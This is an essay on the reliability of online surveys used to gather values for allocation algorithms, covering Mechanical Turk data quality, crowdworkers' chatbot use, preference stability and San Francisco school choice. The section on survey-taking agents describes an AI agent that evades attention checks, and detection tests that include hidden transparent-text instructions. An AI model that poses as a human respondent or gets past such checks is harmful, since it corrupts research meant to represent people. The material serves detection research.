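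People with less education fail comprehension checks more often, so excluding those who fail skews the sample toward graduates. If 30% of a sample of 1,000 have a degree, and 60% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates pass, then 180 graduates and 210 non-graduates remain, and the share of graduates rises from 30% to 46%. Weighting can restore the 30% share, but the 210 non-graduates who passed then also have to represent the 490 who failed. This works only if those who failed would have given similar answers once they understood the question.

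Online samples tend to be more educated than the population even before any such exclusions. In Saha and colleagues' second study, 43% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 29% of the population, even though the team had run an extra round of recruitment aimed mainly at people without one. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) used no attention checks, partly because such checks produce samples with too few young and less educated people.

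Aymeric and Magdalou based their main statistical analysis on the 448 people who had passed every test question, and accepted that this made the sample more educated. Föhn (2025), in *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision‐Making*, kept respondents who gave inconsistent answers in a survey of 4,745 Swiss adults about the future of primary healthcare. The survey asked one question twice, and the 26% who answered it differently the second time tended to have less education and to know less about health. Föhn included them because a study meant to inform policy should represent the whole population.

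Both papers sensibly compare the results with and without the people who failed. Föhn's conclusions were much the same either way. In the French survey, acceptance rose from 38% to 52% when those people were excluded. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what the public thinks, because the first includes people who misunderstood and the second leaves out more than half of the sample.

Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, offer a partial solution. They point out that the checks can misclassify people, since some pass by luck and others understand but slip up. In one experiment they reanalysed, each of three comprehension questions had a pass rate of about 82%, but only 66% of people passed all three. They estimate that more than 66% had understood.

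Their method uses three separate checks and estimates how reliable each one is from the pattern of passes and failures. It assumes that among people with the same true understanding and similar backgrounds, a mistake on one check doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The method can estimate the effect of a message on people who understood it, without assuming that everyone who failed a check misunderstood it. But it doesn't show what the others would think if they understood the message, which a survey of the whole public's values would need to know.

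Verheyden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to answers from people who understand the rules better. This is gentler than excluding people, but it still gives less say to those with less education, and Saha and colleagues warn that biased algorithms are likely to harm them most. It also uncomfortably resembles a literacy test for voters.

Verheyden and colleagues' other suggestion is more promising. They propose putting short quiz questions in the survey and explaining the point to anyone who gets one wrong. People who fail at first can then stay in the sample, but they should get a new question after the explanation. Otherwise, someone who guesses on a four-option question and then guesses again among the remaining three has a 50% chance of passing without understanding anything.

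## Bots, language models and the closure of Mechanical Turk

Quizzes and explanations help respondents who are trying to answer, but by 2024 many people taking surveys on Mechanical Turk weren't trying. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, gave the same survey to 100 people on Prolific, 100 on Connect (CloudResearch's platform), 400 unscreened Mechanical Turk workers, and 600 Mechanical Turk workers who had completed more than 500 tasks and had an approval rate above 95%. The survey contained 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, so answers to the two should be negatively correlated.

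On Prolific and Connect, all 27 correlations were negative. In both Mechanical Turk samples, 26 of the 27 were significantly positive.

| Pair of statements | Connect | Prolific | Mechanical Turk, unscreened | Mechanical Turk, experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks a lot / rarely talks | −0.56 | −0.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Sleeps soundly / sleeps badly | −0.83 | −0.66 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Extrovert / introvert | −0.85 | −0.75 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
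| Democrat / Republican | −0.64 | −0.64 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Random clicking would only pull the correlations towards zero. They were positive, so many people must have given similar answers to everything, for instance by choosing "agree" all the way down the page. Kay also calculated the correlation for each person separately. It was positive for 48% of the unscreened workers, 43% of the experienced ones, 1% of people on Connect and nobody on Prolific.

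The usual checks didn't fix the data. Kay dropped anyone who spent less than two seconds per statement, gave the same answer to more than half the survey's statements in a row, or failed at least two of four instructions such as "Choose strongly disagree for this item". This removed 47% of the unscreened workers and 61% of the experienced ones, yet 18 pairs in the first sample and seven in the second were still significantly positively correlated. The higher failure rate among experienced workers suggests that requesters had been approving careless work for years, which would make the approval rate a poor filter.

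How much this harms a survey of values depends on the survey's format. Suppose that 40% of respondents agree with every statement they are shown. Among the attentive remainder, 40% agree that younger patients should get kidneys first and 30% agree that older patients should. Measured support is then 0.6 × 40% + 40% = 64% for putting the young first and 58% for putting the old first, so both policies appear to have a majority. Pairwise comparisons are less affected. If the software shuffles the positions, a worker who always clicks on the left-hand patient adds about equally to both sides, which narrows the gap between the scores but rarely changes their order.

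### Careful workers were still there

Kay's conclusion that the average dataset from Mechanical Turk "simply cannot be trusted" is fair for surveys run the way most researchers ran them in 2024, but some workers were still reliable. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested 1,331 workers between May and September 2024. Their questionnaires included each item twice in different words and, as checks, simple arithmetic such as 17 − 12 and statements with an obvious answer. Workers with Amazon's "Masters" status almost never missed a check and answered consistently. Unscreened workers and those with approval rates of at least 95% missed many checks and answered inconsistently.

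In a pilot, the strictest set of checks removed 80% to 85% of the workers recruited without the Masters requirement. Workers failed if they did not completely disagree that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. Almost all the Masters passed even these checks. Shimoni and Axelrod looked at 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used Mechanical Turk and found that only one required Masters, while two-thirds set no requirement.

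An earlier comparison, *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023), supports the same conclusion. The researchers ran one survey on several platforms without funding from any of them. They counted respondents as high-quality if they passed at least four of five attention checks, had a unique location and IP address, took at least three minutes, wrote nothing meaningless in an optional comment box and said their own data were good.

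| | Mechanical Turk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality respondents | 26% | 62% | 68% | 53% | 53% |
| Recognised a video they had just seen | 52% | 82% | 83% | 75% | 73% |
| Correlation between two answers to the same question | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Cost per high-quality respondent | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 | $0 |

The 26% figure is probably too harsh, because two honest people in one household can share a location. But the video test doesn't depend on location. Participants chose among three descriptions, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. If everyone who didn't remember the video guessed at random, about 28% of the Mechanical Turk workers remembered it, compared with 75% of the people on Prolific. Yet 98% of those Mechanical Turk workers had correctly multiplied three by four, so simple arithmetic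 is a very weak attention check.

The repeated question asked whether the government should invest in green energy, which is a value judgement. If attentive workers were as consistent as people on Prolific, where the correlation was 0.87, and the rest answered at random with the same average and spread, a correlation of 0.54 implies that about 38% answered at random (1 − 0.54/0.87).

The CloudResearch participants in this study were also Mechanical Turk workers. CloudResearch posted the survey on Amazon's platform but admitted only workers it had vetted. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company had assessed about 165,000 workers and blocked about 65,000 of them. Several of the paper's authors work for CloudResearch, but the independent results of Douglas and colleagues support the claim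 that vetting helped.

*Are We The Baddies?* argues that researchers who pay little may get the data they deserve. Pay within a single study can't explain the differences between platforms, since Kay paid $1.15 and Douglas and colleagues paid 96 cents on each platform where they could set the rate, apart from the students. But years of low pay may have driven careful workers away from Mechanical Turk, where the minimum was one cent per task. Prolific required at least $8 an hour.

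#### Older surveys

The lopsided votes in the kidney survey of 2016–17 suggest that it was not full of careless answers, and none of this evidence shows that it was. Hauser and colleagues date a surge in concern to a "bot crisis" in 2018, and Douglas and colleagues cite evidence that quality on the platform had fallen since 2015. An old survey has to be judged by its own quality checks, and many surveys had none.

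The same caution applies to Webb and Tangney's (2022) judgement that only 14 of the 529 participants (2.6%) in their mental-health study on Mechanical Turk were genuine human respondents. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, object that readers have applied this percentage to the whole platform, although Webb and Tangney said they weren't assessing all Mechanical Turk data.

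### Were they bots?

Many apparent bots were probably people. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, Leib Litman of CloudResearch describes a global trade in filling out surveys for money. People bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker accounts on Facebook, and some supposed bots turned out to be people in other countries who knew little English.

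The answers to one of Kay's questions fit this account. When asked whether they were a large language model, 37% of the unscreened workers said yes and another 27% answered "English", as if asked which language they spoke. A program instructed to pass as human would be unlikely to say yes so often, so many of these answers seem more likely to have come from people who couldn't read the question. The distinction matters little for a survey of values, because neither a program nor a person who can't read the question can give a considered view of who should get a kidney.

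### Forty-six summaries

Language models gave workers another way to complete tasks without doing the work themselves. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the best-known figure, estimating that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used such a model. When Amazon announced the platform's closure, Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) reported that as many as 46% of the platform's workers used AI to complete tasks, and TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk, which let humans beat AI* (2026) called the study a survey.

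Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL paid workers a dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. Forty-four workers took part around 1 June 2023, and the researchers analysed 46 summaries. They did not ask the workers whether they had used AI.

The researchers trained a classifier to infer who had used a model, using the original abstracts, 128 summaries that people had written for an earlier study, and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It was right 97% to 99% of the time on examples held back from training. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be synthetic, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely. The familiar range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects two cut-offs and leaves out the uncertainty from such a small sample. Including that uncertainty widens the range to 20% to 61%.

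Records of the workers' keystrokes support the classifier's labels. The classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it labelled ten as synthetic, even at the stricter cut-off.

The result is credible for this task, but summarising a medical abstract is tedious work that a chatbot can do easily. Choosing between two kidney patients takes one click, and copying the question into a chatbot would take longer than answering it. The figure is more relevant to surveys that ask people to explain their values in writing.

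Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third had used a model. They then tested ways to prevent this with another 720 people. The estimate was 28% with no restrictions. It fell to 16% when they told people not to use a model and showed the text as an image, which prevents copying. Asking people afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 who showed the clearest signs of using a model admitted it.

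### No right answer to check

If a worker has a chatbot write an opinion about kidney patients, the answer is useless to a researcher unless the worker holds that opinion, however well written it is. A requester who only needs a receipt added up loses nothing if the chatbot's total is correct. In the Prolific experiment, the synthetic summaries even kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the human ones, 40% compared with 31%.

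Chatbot-written answers are also hard to detect, because a value judgement has no known correct answer to compare them with. Researchers can catch random clicking by asking a question twice or by including contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". But a chatbot will often give the same answer both times, and it won't usually agree with both statements.

Chatbots' answers also resemble one another more than people's do. The synthetic summaries scored 46% on the researchers' measure of similarity, and the human ones scored 27%. Unlike random clicking, similar answers can reverse a majority, as can shared misreadings of a fairness rule. Suppose that 45% of people would choose patient A over patient B, and that 30% of respondents don't answer for themselves.

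| What the three in ten do | Measured support for patient A |
|---|---|
| Click at random | 0.7 × 45% + 15% = 46.5% |
| Copy a chatbot that always picks A | 0.7 × 45% + 30% = 61.5% |

The damage would be smaller if workers used several chatbots that disagreed. But the 21 models in the five-country study of chatbot answers leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values, so using different models wouldn't help much on some questions.

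### Agents that take surveys

An AI agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself, can complete a whole survey, whereas a worker who consults a chatbot still has to open it. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that gave coherent, plausible answers and evaded a wide range of checks. Westwood, who built the agent, concludes that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response".

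In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI agent can get through one survey much more easily than it can stay on a platform that verifies identities and tracks behaviour over time. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound, and researchers can test it by measuring how many agents are on the platforms.

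In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents among respondents on seven platforms. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught many agents but almost no people. One measures typing rhythm. Another checks for knowledge that a model has but most people lack. Two use instructions in transparent text that software reads but people don't see. The fifth is Google's reCAPTCHA. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one test.

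| Source | Respondents | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Mechanical Turk clearly did worst, although with only 100 respondents its margin of error is about ten points either way. Not every respondent who failed was an agent, since a person who looks up an answer or pastes text can also fail. The tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were, but they never caught an agent built with full knowledge of them. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1, so surveys are safe from such agents only while they stay expensive.

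Respondents also made a value judgement by rating how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. Excluding respondents who failed lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which removed about three-quarters of the gap. Zhang and colleagues treat the high ratings as contamination, which is correct for answers written by an agent. But a person who cheats with AI may sincerely think it acceptable, and in that case excluding them removes a real opinion from the sample.

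These tests may also miss people who get help from a chatbot on only a few questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though some of this was surely innocent. In the earlier summarising task on Prolific, the classifier flagged only 55% of the summaries by participants who had copied text.

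### What researchers do about it

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Only five had used automated detectors, which are unreliable.

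Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, usually warnings and attention checks. After finding suspect answers, 25 excluded them, while 13 took no action against the workers. Seventeen rejected submissions based on clues that could be wrong. The respondents were volunteers and probably more worried than most researchers. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

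Velutharambath and colleagues think crowdsourcing can survive if researchers stop treating it as a quick source of data. They accept chatbots for tasks such as polishing grammar or looking up facts, but advise against them when a study measures attitudes or personal experience. If preventing chatbot use is essential and can't be done online, they suggest supervised sessions or a laboratory. Supervision is sensible for a survey of values, but it gives up the speed and low cost that attracted researchers to Mechanical Turk.

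### The closure

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026. In late August, it announced that the platform would close on 30 September, giving no reason beyond an "assessment" of its services. Amazon has since confirmed on its website that the platform closed permanently on that date. Requesters had until 30 October to accept or reject finished work, after which Amazon approved the rest automatically.

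Krystal Kauffman of Turkopticon, which represents the workers, writes in *Mechanical Turk Is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that only a fraction of workers saw the closure announcement on their screens. Most of those she encountered heard about it from one another. In her view, the people whose labour made automation possible are its least visible part.

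Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, had worked on the platform since 2008, when she was on maternity leave. Mint reports that she said it had been declining for years, with Amazon apparently investing less in it while workers moved to rivals. After the closure, she argued in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* (In These Times, 2026) that human labour had fuelled the rise of AI and could also be used to halt it.

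Much of the work had already moved to other companies. Of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers, 53 had used Prolific and 47 had used Mechanical Turk. According to Mint, Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific recruit people to train AI models. Kay recommends Prolific and Connect for academic surveys.

### Repeating the older studies

Researchers can no longer rerun a Mechanical Turk study on the original platform. If a new survey on Prolific produced different kidney weights, the cause could be the different participants, a change in opinion since 2017, or errors in either survey. Researchers also can't use Mechanical Turk to ask the original workers whether their views have changed.

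The closure was a smaller loss than it seems, because Mechanical Turk had already changed considerably between 2016 and 2024. Rerunning the kidney survey in 2024 might have replaced the original workers' value judgements with answers from people who agree with everything. Researchers can still reanalyse the published counts from 2017, but Amazon will keep transaction histories available only until 28 January 2027.

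Repeating the kidney survey on Prolific would cost about $376 for 289 people, including the 30% fee that Douglas and colleagues paid. This assumes the original pay of a dollar for about seven minutes, or $8.57 an hour, which is already above Prolific's minimum. The participants would probably be more attentive than workers were in Mechanical Turk's last years, but the comparison of Prolific with Ipsos suggests that an attentive sample isn't necessarily representative.

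## Kidney allocation again: the same people asked over several sessions

Even an attentive respondent may answer the same question differently a week later, and a survey that asks each person once can't detect this. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies that tested for this by showing the same people the same kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

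The participants came from Prolific. Each session contained 60 pairs of invented patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session. The researchers meant three of the six to be easy and three to divide opinion. They shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their traits to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. For the first study, they recruited 30 people and analysed the responses of 19. For the second, they recruited 82, analysed the responses of 52 and showed each repeated pair twice a session. The patients in the second study differed in the years of life they would gain from a transplant, the hours they could work afterwards, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list and their weight.

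In the second study, people gave their usual answer to the easy pairs at least 99% of the time. On the three divisive pairs, 12% to 14% of answers went against the person's usual choice. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any of the six pairs. The paper's abstract gives 10% to 18% for controversial cases, but its tables show 10% to 14% for the four pairs that actually divided people in either study.

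Few of these changes were misclicks. After each choice in the second study, people were asked to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain the changes either. On the divisive pairs, people took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice, compared with 9 to 10 seconds when they followed it.

Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much importance they gave each trait. People changed their answers most often when the two patients scored almost equally on these estimates. The pairs that divided the sample were also the ones on which individuals changed their answers, so researchers who can run only one session can treat disagreement between participants as a rough warning that individuals' answers may change.

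### How often people changed their answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with far more people, recruited through Qualtrics. They planned five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session again had 60 pairs, took about 22 minutes and showed six repeated pairs twice. The patients now had eight traits.

The repeated pairs varied in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven traits favoured one patient and a single trait favoured the other. In the two hardest, the traits split four against four. In one of these, the first patient had waited longer, could work more hours, had no criminal record and was of normal weight. The second had more children to support, would gain more years of life, didn't drink and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

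The main measure is response stability, the share of the time that a person picks their own usual patient:

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person chose their usual patient}}{\text{times the person saw the pair}}$$

Someone who attends all five sessions sees each repeated pair ten times. If they choose patient A eight times and patient B twice, their response stability is 0.8, meaning they went against their usual choice 20% of the time. The lowest possible score is 0.5, because the usual choice is whichever patient they chose more often.

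A score of 0.8 makes a person seem more consistent than they are. If they have an 80% chance of choosing A each time, two separate surveys would get different answers from them 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The measure also overstates the consistency of people who have no preference. Ten coin tosses seldom give exactly five heads, so someone choosing at random ten times would usually pick one patient more often than the other. Their average score would be about 0.62, or 0.66 if they attended only three sessions, which is a change rate of only 34% to 38%.

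The actual rates averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair, and were lowest for the two easiest pairs. The highest average was more than half the rate that tossing a coin would produce.

Random changes in people's answers partly cancel out across a large sample, so they matter little where most people agree, but they can decide a close vote. In the original kidney survey, Mechanical Turk workers split 151 to 138 on one pair. If they had changed their answers as often as the Prolific participants did on divisive pairs, asking them again would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of reversing the result.

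### Most of the sample left

Of the 1,410 people who took part in the Qualtrics study, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Only 404 of them gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 finished all five. The results therefore describe those 404 people, 29% of those who began. Boerstler and colleagues kept 63% of their recruits, although they required five sessions' worth of answers.

People who answer kidney questions for more than an hour are probably more conscientious than those who leave, in which case the true rate of change is higher than the measured one. For example, if the 404 changed 20% of their answers on a hard pair and the other 823 who passed the checks would have changed 30%, the rate for everyone would be about 27%. But the measured rate could also be too high, if people with firm views got bored of repeating them and left.

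The paper doesn't compare the people who stayed with the people who left. It gives age, race and gender for the whole pool, in which only 16% were over 50. The researchers asked about education, religion and politics at the end of the fifth session, so they don't have this information for people who had left by then, and weighting can't correct for differences in those traits.

Collecting values over several sessions costs more than doing it in one, and most participants may drop out before the end. At $12 an hour, five sessions cost about $22 per person, compared with $1 for the original kidney survey.

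### Noise, fatigue, shortcuts or a change of mind

An answer can change for several reasons, and a designer who wants an algorithm to follow people's values should treat them differently.

| Why the answer changed | Which answers the designer should use |
|---|---|
| Noise, such as a passing mood or a distraction | An average of all of them |
| Fatigue | Those from before the person got tired |
| A shortcut, such as ignoring most traits to save effort | The earlier ones, unless the person stands by the simpler rule |
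| A considered change of mind | The latest ones |

When a person's answer changes between sessions, the new answer should count for more than the old one only if they changed their mind after careful thought. It is hard to tell which changes are of this kind.

Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They then split the 404 people at the median on two measures: response stability, and how closely a person's models agreed from one session to the next. Of these people, 147 were in the stable half on both measures and 153 were in the unstable half on both. A median split always labels half of a sample unstable, so these numbers don't show how common instability is. Over the sessions, the stable group relied increasingly on the trait that mattered most to them, while the unstable group used more traits and kept changing how much importance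 they gave to each.

The stable people's pattern could come from fatigue or reflection. Someone might consider dependants, drinking and years of life gained in the first session, but only years gained in the last. They may have got tired and started looking for one line on the screen, or they may have thought about it between sessions and decided that having children shouldn't give anyone priority for a kidney. Both explanations produce the same clicks, and so the same weights in a model fitted to them, so collecting more clicks won't show which is right.

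The timing of the sessions helps a little in separating tiredness, noise and real drift. Tiredness should build up during a session and wear off before the next, although boredom with the whole study wouldn't wear off. Pure noise shouldn't depend on the gap between sessions, but a person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). So there was probably some real drift, but not much over about a week.

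Boerstler and colleagues made a similar comparison. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, made the same choice in about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people did so in about 74%. This small gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each single-session model was trained on at most 60 answers, while the models of different people used all of their sessions. Even for an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed in only about 88% of pairs.

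Participants who finished all five sessions of the Qualtrics study also rated how much each trait had influenced their choices. Those with stable answers tended to say more traits mattered than their choices reflected. Their stable answers therefore look more like the result of a shortcut than of conviction, though they may also have overstated the traits' influence to seem thorough.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect reasons as well as choices. One easy way would be to show people two of their own conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. Some people would no doubt adjust their answers just to look consistent, but a designer would still have better evidence than a guess. Participants in both studies had no new information and nobody to argue with, so we can't learn much from either study about how discussion changes minds.

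#### What instability does to predictions

Keswani and colleagues also trained three kinds of AI model to predict people's choices. The error rate was higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 16 percentage points for a small neural network trained on one person's answers and 5 for a language model trained on everyone's. The paper's introduction gives the gap as "5-16%", which could be misread as a relative increase.

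Some of that gap is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual choice at random 20% of the time, even a perfect model of their values will be wrong 20% of the time. But for the unstable group, models trained on a single session usually did worse the further ahead they predicted. This is better evidence of a problem, because errors wouldn't grow if the changes were only noise. An algorithm trained on these people's values would start to go out of date within days.

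### When people may decline to choose

People who can't decide between two patients but have to pick one may pick differently each time without changing their view. Neither of the repeated studies let participants choose to flip a coin, an option that one group of Mechanical Turk workers studied by McElfresh and colleagues used in 30% of their answers. If three in ten people were undecided about a pair and guessed whenever they saw it, while everybody else always gave the same answer, the measured rate of change would be about 11%, not far from the rate on the divisive pairs in the Prolific study.

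That explanation is probably too generous, because undecided people don't simply guess. Workers who weren't given the option of a coin flip often leaned heavily towards one patient, so forcing a choice can produce both unsteady answers and steady ones that people don't much believe in.

A second experiment by McElfresh and colleagues looked into why people flip. Another 132 Mechanical Turk workers judged 40 pairs each with the coin available, and 26 of them never used it. For each of the other 106, the researchers tested which of several rules best predicted the person's answers:

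| When the person flips the coin | People for whom this rule fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients seem about equally deserving | 29 |
| Both patients seem very deserving | 22 |
| One patient seems far more deserving than the other | 11 |
| Neither patient seems deserving enough | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every trait | 0 |

A neural network fitted best for 30 people, though it doesn't explain why people flip, and two standard models fitted best for the remaining six. The researchers had only 20 answers per person to fit each rule, so the exact counts aren't very reliable. Chance may explain some of the 11 people matched to the odd rule in the third row, under which people refuse to choose when the choice ought to be easiest.

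People choose a coin flip for different reasons. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving might be happy for the hospital to use another tie-breaker, such as time on the waiting list. But if people flip because both patients badly need the kidney, they may object to ranking them at all and want a real lottery. A survey that offers a coin flip should also ask people why they chose it.

#### Language models rarely use the coin

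In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models 14 of the pairs of patients that McElfresh and colleagues had given to people. Each model answered the full set 60 times. When the models had to pick a patient, they went against their most common choice in 0.2% to 6% of answers, depending on the model. People went against the majority in 17% of their answers.

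When the models could flip a coin, they almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped most often, but still much less often than people. When the researchers replaced the coin with other options, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", most models still chose a patient. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

You could object that 60 runs of one model are more like one person answering 60 times than like 60 people, and about a fifth of the workers in the second coin experiment never flipped either. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use one model repeatedly, so it matters whether that model's answers reflect the range of human ones. This is convincing if the model is meant to represent the public, but if it is only meant to represent one decisive person, its decisiveness isn't an error.

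Training helped with part of the problem. The team fine-tuned four small open models on 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on the same people's remaining choices. None of the models had flipped a coin before training, but afterwards they did so fairly often. The best model predicted 66% of the decisions correctly, up from 45% and about as good as a simple decision tree. However, the models were still poor at predicting when a person would flip. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped.

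A sample in which many respondents secretly use chatbots would therefore probably look more decisive than a human one.

### Adaptive questions and changing preferences

Unstable preferences are a particular problem for adaptive surveys like the COVID-19 experiment. The most informative questions tend to be those where the options are closely matched, which are also the ones people answer least consistently. The software therefore ends up asking the questions with the least reliable answers.

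This alone is manageable, since the better adaptive method in the simulations by Keswani and colleagues still performed well when people made mistakes on close calls. A change in people's values partway through is a more serious problem.

Suppose someone's first 20 answers show that they care mostly about dependants, so the software starts asking how many extra years of life would outweigh one more child. If the person then decides that dependants shouldn't count at all, these questions are about a trade-off they no longer make, and the software has to correct its early conclusions before it can ask anything useful. A survey with random questions would also contain 20 outdated answers, but its later questions would still cover every trait.

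How much this reduces accuracy depends on the kind of change. In the simulations, accuracy fell less when people kept only the trait they already cared about most than when they kept only one chosen at random. Both adaptive methods recovered worst when people switched to an entirely new set of weights.

The Qualtrics study suggests that real people do something like both. Its stable participants moved towards their favourite trait, the milder case, while the unstable ones kept changing how much weight they gave many traits. Adaptive questions would probably work acceptably for the stable participants and might be no better than random ones for the others. Nobody has tested this directly, since both repeated studies chose most of their pairs at random.

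Keswani and colleagues suggest that the software could ignore a person's first few answers or give more weight to recent ones. This suits people who are still working out what they think, but not people who are getting tired, because it discards their most careful answers and keeps the careless ones. A simple precaution would be to repeat a few early questions near the end. If the answers differ, the software can at least stop relying on what it inferred from the early answers and prompt the person to explain what changed.

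## School assignment in San Francisco: what ranked choices leave out

The people in the repeated kidney studies weren't waiting for a kidney, so nothing in their own lives depended on their answers. Parents in San Francisco have more reason to answer carefully, because since 2011 an algorithm has used their rankings of the city's public schools to decide where their children go. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue from this case that ranking fixed options is a poor way to give people a say in an algorithm. The affected community gave the answers itself, so we can't blame the results on crowdworkers standing in for somebody else.

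Even this sample had gaps. The San Francisco Unified School District's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026) calls for a plan to reach families who left the district or never applied. The ranked choices don't include families who never applied.

### From a list to a school place

A family can rank as many of the 72 elementary schools as it likes. When a school has more applicants than places, some children have priority, such as younger siblings of current pupils and children from areas with the city's lowest test scores. A lottery breaks the remaining ties.

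The district appears to use an algorithm called Top Trading Cycles. Each child points to their favourite school that still has room, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. These choices always form at least one loop of children and schools. Every child in a loop gets a place at the school they pointed to, and the process repeats with the remaining children. If one child has priority at school X but wants Y, and another has priority at Y but wants X, they trade, much as patients swap donors in a kidney exchange. In theory, no family can do better by submitting a false ranking of schools.

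Families didn't behave as assumed in the theory. In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) interviewed 13 parents, analysed 128 Reddit posts and examined 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. They found widespread strategic behaviour, distrust and stress. The district had hoped for more diverse classrooms, but by 2018 many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them.

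Robertson and Salehi write that the district voted in 2018 to stop using the system. According to SFUSD (2018), the unanimous vote only started work on a replacement. The board adopted a new plan in 2020 but never put it into effect. In October 2026 it voted to move to neighbourhood schools. SFUSD (2026) expects a final vote in April 2027 and a start in the 2028–29 school year, so families were still ranking schools eight years after the first vote.

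### Do preferences exist before the question?

Robertson and Salehi reject three assumptions they find in preference-based algorithms. One is that people already have fixed preferences, which a survey only has to collect. San Francisco parents had to work out their preferences, and many toured several schools and struggled with scattered online information. Rebecca Kee of the SF Parents Coalition described facing an empty list as "a very intimidating process" in KALW's *As SFUSD grapples with lottery system, parents say they want better schools* (2026).

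Parents also relied on one another. White, well-off parents told the researchers that their peers strongly preferred a few schools they saw as the best. Such schools often have more white, well-off pupils. Many parents struggled to write a list, then firmly defended it as the best reflection of their child's interests.

A preference can take work to form and still be real. Most people would trust a parent who had visited ten schools over one with an instant opinion about all 72, and other parents can give good advice. But the work is harder for some families than for others. If a visit takes two hours with travel, ten visits take 20 hours, and a parent paid by the hour may lose wages for that time. The algorithm treats a list based on ten visits the same as a list based on a neighbour's remark.

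The interviews probably understate this inequality. In the 2021 study, all 12 parents who answered the demographic questions lived in a household where somebody had a bachelor's degree, and nine lived in one where somebody had a graduate degree. None of the 12 was Black. If these parents found researching schools exhausting, parents with less time and education may well have found it harder, but learning how they coped would have required interviewing them. The district could help both groups by providing better information about schools, without giving up ranked lists.

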